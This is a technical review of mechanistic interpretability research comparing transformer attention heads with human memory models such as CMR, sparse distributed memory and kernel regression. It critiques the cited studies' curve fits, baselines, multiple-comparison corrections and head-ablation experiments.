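| γ | Lag −2 | Lag −1 | Lag 0 | Lag +1 | Lag +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

When γ is 0, only later words match, because a word's vector enters the context only after the word appears. When γ is 1, the curve is symmetric, because contexts on both sides of tⱼ₋₁ resemble it equally. The middle row combines the two and has the human pattern of contiguity with a forward preference. If the drift rate is 1 and γ is 0, only lag +1 matches, and the model recalls the list in order.

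In general, the match is γρ^|lag|, plus (1 − γ)bρ^(lag − 1) at positive lags. Apart from the older context, CMR's predicted curve is therefore the sum of two exponentials, one that falls off on both sides of lag 0 and one that starts at lag +1. Someone could propose the same formula without assuming a drifting context, and it would fit a head equally well.

### CMR as a pair of attention heads

Li and colleagues show that CMR's two sets of links are mathematically a pair of attention heads without softmax. The model stores the links from words to contexts in a matrix, to which each studied word adds tᵢ₋₁fᵢᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by the current word fₖ gives

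Σ tᵢ₋₁(fᵢ · fₖ)

This is a head whose query is the current word, whose keys are the studied words and whose values are their contexts. It finds the earlier occurrence of the same word and returns its context. The links from contexts to words work in the same way and give

Σ fᵢ(tᵢ₋₁ · tₖ)

Now the query is the current context, the keys are the stored contexts, and the values are the words. The two heads form a Q-composition induction head that uses contexts in place of positions.

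The derivation is exact for CMR, but GPT-2 differs from CMR in important ways. Its heads use softmax, and its position vectors are fixed in advance, whereas CMR builds each context from the one before. Li and colleagues suggest that deeper transformers may build up something like a drifting context in their tokens' vectors, but have not tested this. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory Search* (2025) derives a similar correspondence for an older type of network that combines attention with a recurrent state. That state carries over from one word to the next, so comparing it with CMR's context is more natural.

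Li and colleagues also don't determine whether GPT-2's induction heads use Q-composition or K-composition. Their fits test the shape of a head's attention, and both mechanisms can produce the same shape. A researcher could test the mechanism by blocking the output of earlier duplicate-finding heads from reaching an induction head's queries, then blocking the output of previous-token heads from reaching its keys, and seeing which change destroys the pattern.

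### Fitting the heads

For each head, Li and colleagues average the softmax inputs at each lag from −5 to +5. With N = 100 and a(i, j) for the softmax input from token i to token j, the average at a given lag is

average = Σ a(s + N, s + lag) / (N − 2|lag|), summed over s from |lag| + 1 to N − |lag|

This reduces a head to 11 numbers, each an average over 90 to 100 tokens. In GPT-2 small's induction heads, these averages are higher within two positions of lag 0 than four or more positions away, and higher at positive lags than at negative ones.

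They then look for the CMR curve closest to the 11 numbers. CMR has four adjustable parameters: the drift rates for study and recall, γ, and an inverse temperature that scales the curve. Li and colleagues tried 20 values of the first, 21 of the second and 11 of the third, for 4,620 combinations (own arithmetic). Calculating the curves took 90 hours on a computing cluster. The remaining error is the CMR distance:

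CMR distance = average over lags of (CMR value − measured average)² / Var(measured average)

For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian curve, which also has four parameters: height, centre, width and vertical offset. They fitted both curves to heads from 12 models: GPT-2, eight Pythia models, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B.

| Heads with the highest matching scores | Average CMR distance | Average Gaussian distance |
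|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| Top 50 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Top 100 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Top 200 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

The value for the top 50 is odd. If the top 20 average 0.11 and the top 50 average 0.05, the other 30 heads in the top 50 must average about 0.01, and the next 50 must average about 0.19 (own arithmetic). This is possible, but the 0.05 could also be a misprint.

CMR is flexible enough to fit other heads that attend near a repeated token, so a low CMR distance doesn't show that a head is an induction head. For example, CMR fits a duplicate token head in GPT-2, which attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token. This head's curve peaks at lag 0, as CMR's does when γ is 1. Li and colleagues speculate that heads with a low CMR distance and a low matching score may carry information about several upcoming tokens.

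### What a distance of 1.0 means

Li and colleagues divide the squared error by a variance, but do not say whether it is the variance over lags or over tokens. In their appendix on scale, they discuss only why attention has a larger scale than human recall, and suggest, for example, that people have other goals besides predicting the next word.

If the variance is computed over the 11 lags, a flat line at the average height has a distance of 1. A CMR distance of 0.11 then means CMR explains 89% of the variation between lags, which is a good fit even for a model that uses four parameters to fit 11 numbers. The Gaussian has a distance of 0.97 to 1.0, so it explains almost none of the variation.

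But a Gaussian should do much better than that. It can fit a single spike at lag +1 perfectly if it is narrow enough, and it also fits CMR's own curves well. For example, extending the middle row of the table above to lags from −5 to +5 gives a typical human-like curve, which a Gaussian centred at 1.2 with a width of 1.8 fits with a distance of about 0.05 (own arithmetic). A Gaussian should therefore not fit so badly on heads that CMR fits closely. The most likely explanation is that the fitting software often got stuck on a flat line. If the variance is over tokens instead, a distance of 1.0 means something different and might not indicate a poor fit. On either reading, the gap between 0.1 and 1.0 is weak evidence that CMR fits better than a simple bell curve. Li and colleagues' code is public, so a researcher could repeat the fits with better starting values.

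In GPT-2 small, one group of heads has CMR distances around 0.1 and another is spread around 2.4. On the reading with lags, the second group fits CMR worse than a flat line. This could happen because GPT-2's softmax inputs are often negative and CMR's curve, as described, has no constant that moves it up or down, unlike the Gaussian.

Suppose a head's average softmax input is 5 at lag +1 and 0 at the other ten lags. CMR fits this exactly, with a distance of 0. Subtracting 3 from every softmax input leaves the attention weights unchanged, but if CMR's curve can't go below zero, the distance rises to 4.0 (own arithmetic). Some heads that appear unlike CMR may therefore just have a large offset. Subtracting each curve's mean before comparing them would remove this effect.

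Li and colleagues count heads with a distance below 0.5 as CMR-like. They chose this limit after looking at the two groups and at individual curves. Heads near 1, and many between 0.6 and 0.8, had curves unlike people's. A limit of 0.1 gave similar results.

### Before and after softmax

Fitting softmax inputs instead of attention weights also hides how sharply a head attends. The table shows the result of multiplying the human-like row from the CMR example by a scale factor, then applying softmax across the five tokens (own arithmetic).

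| | Lag −2 | Lag −1 | Lag 0 | Lag +1 | Lag +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMR match | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Weight at a scale of 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Weight at a scale of 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

The head in the second row attends almost evenly, while the head in the third retrieves a single token. Both have a CMR distance of zero because CMR's inverse temperature absorbs the difference in scale. A head can therefore have a human-like curve before softmax and still put almost all its attention on the successor. This matters in practice because Li and colleagues report that attention scores and human recall differ in scale. Applying softmax to the fitted curve and measuring its total variation distance from the actual attention weights would show whether the resemblance to human recall holds after softmax.

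The 11 lags also leave out the start token and most of the list, so a head could put 95% of its weight on the start token and still have a very low CMR distance based on the remaining weight.

Averaging over tokens can also make a head's attention resemble the predicted pattern. Suppose a head attends only to lag +1 for 60% of tokens, only to +2 for 30% and only to −1 for 10%. Its average attention falls off gradually around the repeated token, although its attention for any single token does not. Human recall curves are averages of this kind, because a person recalls one word at a time. But in CMR, every recall starts from graded matches with all the nearby words. The spread between tokens at each lag would distinguish a head whose attention is graded for every token from one that attends to different single lags, but a fit to the averages can't.

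### Where CMR-like heads occur and how they develop

Most of GPT-2 small's heads in the middle and late layers have a low CMR distance, and Pythia, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B have a similar pattern. This agrees with other research that found induction heads mainly in middle layers. An induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer, so it can't appear in the first layer. Part of the pattern would therefore exist whether or not heads resemble human memory.

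As Pythia trains, its loss on the repeated list drops sharply over the first ten checkpoints that Li and colleagues examined, while the fitted drift rates rise. The drift rate for recall ends up higher than the rate for study. In the middle layers of the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, the fitted inverse temperature increases. People who are better at free recall also tend to have stronger temporal clustering and a higher inverse temperature. The best-fitting heads have drift rates in a similar range to people's.

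Li and colleagues explain the similarity in terms of usefulness. If a person has stored the next word badly, a drift rate below 1 lets a nearby word keep recall going. It is less clear why a head would benefit from this on the repeated list, where the successor is always the right answer and weight on any other token can only make the prediction worse.

These analyses use heads selected in two ways, by matching score and by CMR distance. Selecting by CMR distance guarantees that the chosen heads fit CMR well, so their low distances are not evidence for the theory, though their drift rates and layers can still be informative. The matching score is a fairer criterion because it doesn't involve CMR, but it favours heads with a peak at lag +1, a shape CMR can easily produce. Selecting heads on one random list and measuring their distance on another would at least remove the effect of chance.

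### Removing the CMR-like heads

To see whether these heads matter in ordinary text, Li and colleagues removed the 10% of heads with the lowest CMR distance from each model (about 14 in GPT-2 small). They ran the models on 2,000 passages of at least 512 tokens each from C4, a collection of web text. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. A model that uses context well predicts the later token better, so a lower score indicates better in-context learning.

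In most models, removing these heads left the score worse than removing the same number of random heads did. The effect was clearest in models that already used context well, such as GPT-2 and Qwen-7B. The Pythia models scored close to zero even before any heads were removed, which could mean that they learn little from context or that the passages differ from their training text.

Li and colleagues give two more reasons for caution. Other heads can compensate for the removed ones, and the removed heads may matter because of some property other than their similarity to episodic memory. The second concern is serious because the CMR-like heads include many induction heads, which other researchers had already linked to in-context learning. Removing induction heads with a narrow spike at lag +1, and separately those with a broad, human-like curve, would show whether the breadth adds anything.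 The comparison with random heads also mixes the effect of the heads with that of their location, because the random heads came from any layer while the CMR-like heads are concentrated in the middle and late layers.

Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) ask whether induction heads underlie all in-context learning or only the kind that relies on copying.

### Do heads retrieve a neighbourhood or only the next token?

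Later studies used the same kind of list and found a narrower pattern than in people. For *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained their own versions of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, so their results don't describe OpenAI's checkpoints. They repeated lists of 500 tokens, averaged over ten random orders, and counted the heads whose average softmax input between lags −10 and +10 was highest at +1. GPT-2 small had 4 such heads before training on Wikipedia text and 20 after.

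In these heads, the average softmax input fell off gradually at positive lags but not at negative ones. Mistry and colleagues subtracted a general preference for recent tokens, then fitted an exponential to the scores at positive lags. In most heads, the curve fell to about a third of its height within two to four tokens. They conclude that the heads retrieve only a very local context, whereas contiguity in human memory spans a wide range of timescales.

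CMR can reproduce this one-sided curve with γ = 0, as in the first CMR table. The average time constant in GPT-2 small, 3.1 tokens, corresponds to a drift rate of 0.69 (own arithmetic), almost the same as the 0.7 that Li and colleagues use to illustrate human-like recall. A head with this curve could therefore have a low CMR distance even though it lacks the backward half of the human pattern, so a low distance alone can't establish that a head resembles human memory.

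The measured widths, however, come from Wikipedia models that had barely learned to do induction. Their heads' average matching score was 0.0024, up from 0.0007 before training, which is the score uniform attention gives (own arithmetic). A version trained on 10 billion tokens of web text reached 0.05, but its curves were too irregular for Mistry and colleagues to fit a time constant.

Mistry and colleagues also tested the models' predictions. They gave each model a list of 500 random tokens, then repeated one token from the middle. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the token at lag +1 had risen about tenfold. Removing the heads with a matching score above 0.01, about 5% of the total, eliminated this preference. Removing other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect, especially in the models trained on web text. These heads were a better control than Li and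 colleagues' random heads.

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment on four larger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each with and without instruction training, and averaged over 5,000 random orders. Where the models had a clear peak, it was usually at lag +1. The version of Mistral without instruction training peaked at lag 0 instead, and Llama's curve was almost flat. People favour lag +1, then −1, +2 and −2, but the models' probabilities did not show this wider preference for nearby lags.

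This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' broader curves, which are averages of softmax inputs in single heads. Bajaj and colleagues instead measure the model's final prediction, after softmax has sharpened the attention and other heads have contributed. A broad curve before softmax can become a near-spike after it, as the table of scale factors shows.

The next table gives the probability of the token at lag +1 for the models with a clear peak there. The first column is for the intact model, except that the instruction-trained models have one random head removed.

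| Model | Before removal | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.0713 | 0.0021 | 0.0048 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0027 |
| Gemma-2-9b, instruction-trained | 0.0050 | 0.0016 | 0.0144 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | 0.0437 | 0.0142 | 0.0687 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | 0.0054 | 0.0002 | 0.0059 |

Removing induction heads lowered the probability in all five models. Removing random heads raised the probability in four models, but in the Gemma model without instruction training, it was almost as damaging as removing induction heads. The probabilities are all small. Guessing evenly among the 500 listed tokens would give each a probability of 0.002, so a single repeated token is a weak cue for most of these models.

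The models do much better with clearer instructions. Bajaj and colleagues showed Llama and Qwen several lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and had them copy a new list. The instruction-trained Llama moved correctly to the next letter 98% of the time. Its score fell to 28% without 50 of its induction heads and to 90% without 50 random heads. Removing 100 heads made the difference less clear. The instruction-trained Qwen then scored 25% without induction heads and 0% without random ones.

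The induction scores that Bajaj and colleagues report cast doubt on how well the study isolated induction heads. The scores average 0.26 to 0.54 over all the heads in a model. By their definition, a typical head would put between a quarter and half of its attention on the successor of a repeated token. This is hard to reconcile with the few strong induction heads in GPT-2 small, or with the large share of attention that sinks usually take. If the scores measure something else, the ranking used to choose which heads to remove may also be wrong, although the removals did have different effects.

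*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, found the preference for lag +1 in four transformers and in three state-space or recurrent models, which carry information forward in a running state. Removing a small fraction of that state's channels weakened the preference, much as removing induction heads did in the transformers. Since such different architectures can recall a list in order, establishing that attention does the retrieving requires measurements inside the heads, not just the model's predictions.

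## Baselines, rival explanations and interventions

An attention head can match a memory model without acting as a memory. The match might come from the architecture, from the text, or from searching many heads until one fits. Baselines can rule out these causes, but another theory may still predict the same match, or the rest of the model may not use the head's output.

### Untrained networks and shuffled text

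The simplest baseline is to run the same analysis on a GPT-2 with random parameters. This network has learned nothing, so any pattern it shows comes from the architecture or the analysis. For example, softmax has its exponential form before training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard methods of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper reproduces the error with a randomly initialized BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the network's activations correlate with whether a sentence is positive or negative, at p < 0.05 before correction for the number of tests. A correction should remove these correlations, but results that clearly beat chance and do no better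 than a random network are harder to catch.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested an automated score for how well a short description explains a feature of a network's activations. Trained and randomized transformers got similar scores.

Neither of these papers tests attention weights, but Mistry and colleagues include an untrained baseline in their count of heads whose attention peaks at lag +1. GPT-2 small had 4 such heads before training and 20 after. With 21 possible lags, about 7 of the 144 heads would peak at +1 by chance (own arithmetic), so the untrained count is unremarkable and the trained count is about three times chance. An equivalent check of Li and colleagues' fits would count how many heads in an untrained GPT-2 have a CMR distance below 0.5.

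A fully random network has none of the trained network's learned weights, so outperforming it is only weak evidence. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests randomizing a single block or using a partly trained checkpoint. To test a memory model, a researcher could randomize only one head's query and key matrices. If the pattern remains, it doesn't depend on that head's learned query and key weights.

Shuffling the text changes the input but not the trained model. A pattern that survives shuffling depends on the tokens or their positions, not on the order that gives the text its meaning. In a similar control, Gu and colleagues found that sinks in GPT-2 XL were almost as common on random tokens as on ordinary text, so sinks depend little on meaning. Li and colleagues' repeated list needs a different control because its tokens are already in random order. If 100 new tokens replaced the second half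 of the list, an induction head would have nothing to retrieve and should lose its peak, while a head that always attends 99 tokens back would keep it.

### Correcting for the number of heads

If a researcher tests every head at the 5% level and none has the property, about 7 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 36 of GPT-2 large's 720 will still pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives thresholds of about 0.00035 for GPT-2 small and 0.00007 for GPT-2 large (own arithmetic).

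These thresholds are hard to reach with random networks as the baseline. If a trained head beats its counterpart in all of B random networks, the p-value is 1/(B + 1). *The Dead Salmons* points out that 20 networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. With the correction, it takes 2,879 networks for GPT-2 small and 14,399 for GPT-2 large (own arithmetic).

A method that takes less compute is to search each random network in the same way as the trained one and record only its best head. If the trained network's best head beats the best head from every one of the 20 random networks, the p-value is again below 0.05, and the comparison already accounts for the search. However, it shows only that the trained network contains at least one unusual head.

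Li and colleagues' limit of 0.5 has no known false positive rate because it is not a significance test. Counting the heads that fall below 0.5 in random networks would give an estimate of that rate.

### Other training runs and earlier checkpoints

OpenAI's GPT-2 small came from one training run. With different random starting values, a memory-like head might appear elsewhere in the model or not at all.

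Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how much attention differs between training runs. They trained each configuration 50 times for models with 2, 4 and 8 layers, and 5 times for models with GPT-2 small's architecture. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of another run, measuring similarity by the cosine between the two heads' full tables of weights. A head's stability is the average of these highest similarities over all the other runs.

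The middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Training the deeper models with AdamW, an optimizer with a form of weight decay, instead of plain Adam made their heads more stable and left prediction quality almost unchanged.

The stability scores may be too high for the middle layers, because an attention sink makes heads look alike. Two heads that each give 0.9 of their weight to the first token and 0.1 to different tokens have a cosine of 0.99 for that query (own calculation), although they retrieve different things. Bali and colleagues also found that stability falls sharply as prompts lengthen from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the effect could have a simpler cause. The first few tokens of any prompt have few others to attend to, so heads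 agree on them almost automatically, and these tokens make up a larger share of short prompts.

This complicates tests of memory models, because the sharp heads in BERT and many of the CMR-like heads in GPT-2 are in middle layers. A statement about head L5H1 in GPT-2 small describes only one training run, so a claim about models of this kind needs a quantity that recurs between runs, such as the share of heads that fit CMR.

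The point in training when a head appears may be one such quantity. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) followed heads that attend to the previous token in several Pythia models, each trained from different seeds. The heads appeared at similar points in training but in different places in the models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ran the same kind of check on heads that may help with ambiguous words, using all 154 checkpoints from each of nine versions of the smallest Pythia model.

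Checkpoints can also show whether a pattern appears at the same point in training as the ability it is supposed to explain. If a memory-like curve appears long before the model can continue a repeated list, the curve can't be sufficient for that ability. If the two appear together, they may still have a common cause. OpenAI released only the finished GPT-2, so this baseline requires Pythia's checkpoints or a new training run.

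### Three theories with one formula

Kernel regression is the most general rival to the memory models. It estimates an unknown value as a weighted average of known values, and a function called the kernel turns distance into weight:

output = Σ K(distance to key) × value / Σ K(distance to key)

With a Gaussian kernel, the weight is exp(−distance²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine. Substituting this gives softmax attention with β = 1/h², as Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*. A β of 9.4, SDM's reference value for critical distance, corresponds to a bandwidth of 0.33 (own arithmetic).

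Before the majority vote, SDM's read operation has the same form as kernel regression, with the circle intersection as its kernel. A single update of a modern Hopfield network also has this form. Attention weights that look like softmax therefore support all three accounts equally. Kernel regression assumes the least, since it needs no memory locations or energy function. To show that SDM or a Hopfield network is the better account, a researcher has to test a prediction that doesn't follow from kernel regression alone.

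| Question | Binary SDM | Modern Hopfield network | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a visible key get zero weight? | Yes, beyond a fixed distance | No | Depends on the kernel |
| How sharp is attention? | β should suit a useful radius | Any β, which decides which keys merge | Any bandwidth |
| What can a value contain? | Anything | Only what follows from the key | Anything, but similar keys should have similar values |
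| What if the output becomes the next query? | It nears the target if it started within the critical distance | It settles on a pattern or an average | No prediction |

The last row applies to SDM only when it is autoassociative. The prediction about similar values needs an untrained baseline because GPT-2 computes a token's key and value from the same vector, so even random matrices will tend to give similar tokens similar keys and values.

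The first row shows the clearest contrast. Binary SDM gives no weight to keys more than 2d bits from the query, which for 64-bit addresses means a cosine below 1 − d/16. Continuous SDM has no cut-off at that point, but it also gives no weight once the query and key are so far apart that their caps on the sphere stop overlapping. A model that needed some weight at every distance would therefore count against both versions, not only the binary one, as stated earlier in error. The last column gives the difference in softmax input between a perfect match and a key at the binary cut-off, using the least-squares β. All values in the table except the radii were calculated for this report.

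| Radius d | Binary cut-off (cosine) | Continuous cut-off (cosine) | Difference in softmax input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.06 | −0.44 | 8.8 |
| 11 | 0.31 | −0.14 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 8.9 |

The differences in the last column are useful for GPT-2, whose parameters don't fix its cosines. At all three radii, binary SDM gives no weight to keys whose softmax input is about 9 or 10 below that of a perfect match.

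### Sparse attention and compact kernels

A compact kernel gives zero weight beyond a certain distance. Santos and colleagues prove that a known family of sparse alternatives to softmax, called α-entmax, is kernel regression with compact kernels:

K ∝ (1 − distance²/h²)ʳ inside the bandwidth and 0 outside it, with α = 1 + 1/r

As r grows, α approaches 1 and the weights approach softmax. The table shows the results, calculated for this report, of applying four members of the family to the softmax inputs 2, 3 and 1 from the three-token example.

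| Weighting | Kernel | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (α = 1) | Gaussian | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| α = 4/3 | Triweight (r = 3) | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| α = 1.5 | Biweight (r = 2) | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 |
| α = 2, or sparsemax | Epanechnikov (r = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In this family, the bandwidth adapts to each query so that the weights add up to 1. The kernel widens when the best match is far from the query, so at least one key is always in range, and narrows when many keys match equally well. Binary SDM instead uses the same radius for every query. The most similar method in the study is normalized ReLU, an Epanechnikov kernel with a fixed bandwidth. Both methods fail when a query has no key in range, because there are no weights to normalize.

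Santos and colleagues compared the kernels in Memory Mosaics, a design in which each token's query and key are the same unit vector. This makes it an exact case of kernel regression, unlike GPT-2. They trained all their models from scratch.

On simple children's stories, adaptive compact kernels had a lower validation loss than softmax in models with 1 and 8 layers. With 12 layers, all the kernels did equally well except normalized ReLU and a method that gives the nearest keys equal weight.

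A second experiment used artificial languages that a model has to work out from examples in its context. With 1,000 training examples, accuracy was 94.2% for sparsemax, 93.9% for softmax and 84.3% for normalized ReLU. With 40,000, sparsemax and softmax both reached 95.4% and normalized ReLU reached 93.3%. A standard transformer scored 54.5% with 1,000 examples and 95.5% with 40,000, so with little data the choice of kernel mattered much less than the rest of the design.

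The kernels differed more on texts longer than those used in training. In one task, models trained on sequences of length 64 had to recall several stored associations. At 16 times that length, the triweight kernel averaged 89% accuracy, compared with 68% for softmax restricted to the 32 nearest keys. At 64 times the training length, triweight averaged 25% and the restricted softmax 5%. Normalized ReLU averaged 31% at that length, though its best run reached 94%.

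For SDM, these results are mixed. A model can predict text while giving distant keys no weight, as binary SDM requires, but the fixed cut-off that most resembles SDM's was usually worse than an adaptive one. The Epanechnikov kernel also has a different shape from the circle intersection, so a fairer test would use the intersection itself. Santos and colleagues caution that all their models have fewer than a billion parameters. A cut-off alone also wouldn't distinguish SDM from sparse versions of the Hopfield network, which have one too.

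### Attention as a learning rule

The theories so far describe how attention reads from memory. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) studies how attention writes to memory, using research on animal learning to make predictions. The predictions apply to linear attention, which drops softmax and stores all keys and values in a single matrix. Basic linear attention adds each new key-value pair to that matrix. A variant called DeltaNet stores only the difference between the new value and the value the matrix already returns for that key. Qiao shows that this update rule is the Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, in which animals learn from errors in their predictions.

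DeltaNet's rule produces blocking, and simple addition does not. In blocking, an animal first learns that a bell predicts food. When a light then appears with the bell before food, the animal learns little about the light because the bell already predicts the food. Under DeltaNet's rule with a learning rate of a, n earlier trials pairing the bell alone with food reduce what the animal learns about the light by a fraction 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. With a learning rate of 0.5 and three such trials, the reduction is 87.5%.

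Qiao counts results as evidence about trained networks only if training could have changed them, which excludes results that follow from a formula. In small models trained on general association tasks, one measure of blocking was 0.103 for DeltaNet and 0.017 for basic linear attention. The effect is far smaller than the formula allows, but the difference is in the predicted direction, and a second measure gave a consistent result.

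Softmax attention has no exact equivalent among the learning models, and Qiao says the predictions do not carry over to it. Its measured blocking was 0.014. A blocking test would not distinguish between the memory models of GPT-2, because SDM and Hopfield networks also store each pattern without checking what the memory already returns. The test could only count against an error-correcting account. Softmax's response was almost perfectly exponential in the similarity of two cues, but the formula builds this in, so the result is weaker evidence about training than it seems.

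When an animal has stopped responding to a cue, the response often returns after a delay. In the same study, a two-layer DeltaNet seemed to show this too, with 8.11% of the response coming back. The recovery fell to 0.29% when Qiao subtracted, as a baseline, the response to a cue the model had never seen and kept the test within the positions used in training.

### Changing the attention of one head

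The most direct way to test a theory of a head's weights is to change the weights and measure GPT-2's prediction loss. Neither Bricken and Pehlevan nor Li and colleagues report any of the next three tests on GPT-2, so the results of these tests are unknown.

The first intervention multiplies all of one head's softmax inputs by a factor. In the three-token example, a factor of 0.5 lowers the top weight from 0.67 to 0.51. A loss that is lowest at a factor of 1 would not support SDM, because multiplying the inputs is the same as multiplying the query matrix and query bias, which training has already adjusted. The useful result is how steeply the loss rises on either side of 1. If the loss barely changes, the head's β doesn't matter much, however close it is to a reference value.

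An attention sink complicates this test. With a sink at a softmax input of 6, the three tokens share 7% of the weight. Halving all the inputs raises their share to 31%, and doubling them lowers it to 0.3% (own arithmetic). The factor then mostly changes the total weight on the three tokens rather than how that weight is divided among them. Keeping the sink's weight fixed and rescaling only the other tokens' inputs would isolate the effect of sharpness.

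A researcher could also replace softmax in one head with weights from the circle intersection. This can change the weights substantially. In the earlier example of a noisy query, SDM gave the target 68% of the weight and the fitted softmax gave it only 15%. A higher loss would be hard to interpret because the later layers were trained with softmax. Some further training with the new weights would make the comparison fairer, as would a control that moves the same amount of weight at random.

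The third test is to delete the keys that binary SDM ignores. In a model with query-key normalization, a researcher can apply the cosine cut-offs directly. In GPT-2, one could leave the first token in place and mask every other key whose softmax input is more than 10 below the best remaining match. This cut-off is cautious because the best match in a text is rarely perfect. In the example with the noisy query, keys beyond the cut-off hold about a fifth of the softmax weight (own arithmetic), so deleting them is not a negligible change. If the loss hardly changes, the result is consistent with binary SDM, but it could also arise because the contents of many unrelated keys cancel out. Removing the same amount of weight from keys inside the cut-off would show whether distance matters.

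### Compensation after a head is removed

Removing a whole head, as Li and colleagues did with CMR-like heads, tests whether the model uses it. The test can give a false positive or a false negative.

The measured effect of removing a head can be too small because other parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer during factual recall causes another layer to increase its contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for single heads in Pythia-1B, over a million tokens. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to a token's score without passing through later layers. If the direct effect is 2.0, but replacing the head's output with its output from another text lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. The model compensated in this way for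 many heads in later layers, though rarely completely.

LayerNorm causes some of the change seen when a head's output is removed. If the removal shortens the token's vector, LayerNorm scales up what remains. For example, if the head adds 3 at a right angle to a vector of length 4, the sum has length 5. Removing the head reduces the length to 4, so LayerNorm makes everything else 25% larger than it was with the head (own arithmetic).

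*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair comes from heads that were already lowering the score of the model's preferred token before the damage. If one head adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 1 in response, removing the first also removes the subtraction. The score falls by 2 instead of 3, although no part of the model has added anything to replace the lost contribution. The paper finds such heads in GPT-2 small on a well-studied task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names.

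Removing a component can also have too large an effect, because it may create vectors that never occur in normal use, especially when a head's output is set to zero. A head that usually attends to a sink adds nearly the same vector for most tokens, and later layers may depend on that vector even if the head rarely retrieves anything. Zeroing the output removes both this constant vector and anything the head retrieves. Replacing the output with its average over many texts keeps the constant vector and removes only the variation, which is closer to what a memory theory is meant to explain. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats the size of the change as a dose, which differs between replacing a value with zero and replacing it with its average.

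A good ablation would replace a head's output with zero, with its average and with its output on another text, and report the results for each. It would also repeat the test with several heads removed together. If removing a memory-like head matters only when its backup heads are also removed, the model does use that kind of retrieval, but not through that head alone.

### Removing the cues for retrieval

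Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, intervened on the keys. They started from Tulving and Thomson's (1973) encoding specificity principle, which holds that a cue helps a person remember to the extent that it was part of what the person stored. They tested seven language models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, none of them GPT-2.

In the first experiment, Dinh and colleagues exchanged keys and values between pairs of prompts with similar wording but different correct answers. With only the values exchanged, the models gave the other prompt's answer in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. With both keys and values exchanged, the models always gave the other prompt's answer. With only the keys exchanged, they gave the original answer in about 30% to 40% of cases and did not switch to the other prompt's answer. Dinh and colleagues compare this to forgetting,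 in which the content is still there but the search for it fails.

The result fits a memory with separate addresses and contents, but we would expect it under any theory of the attention weights. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so replacing the values replaces what the head passes on.

The second experiment tested whether keywords act as the cues. Dinh and colleagues took 512-token passages from well-known books and kept those that a model could continue word for word for 40 tokens, which left between 31 and 811 passages for each book and model. They listed 20 keywords per book in three ways: by asking GPT-4o, by ranking words by their keys in selected heads, and by using an existing method that scores how much each token affects the output. They then set the keywords' keys to zero in one to four heads per model, or in every head of OLMo 2. As a control, they did the same for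 an equal number of random words.

Disabling keywords generally reduced verbatim recall more than disabling random words, but not in the two Llama 2 models. In OLMo 2, disabling keywords lowered recall sharply, while disabling random words hardly lowered it at all. Dinh and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in charts.

The side effects varied with the list. The existing scoring method reduced recall the most, but it also made the text much more repetitive and less like human writing. Its list for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* included "be", "had", "in" and "by". These words are so common that the method disabled far more of each passage. Its larger effect on recall therefore isn't evidence that its cues were better.

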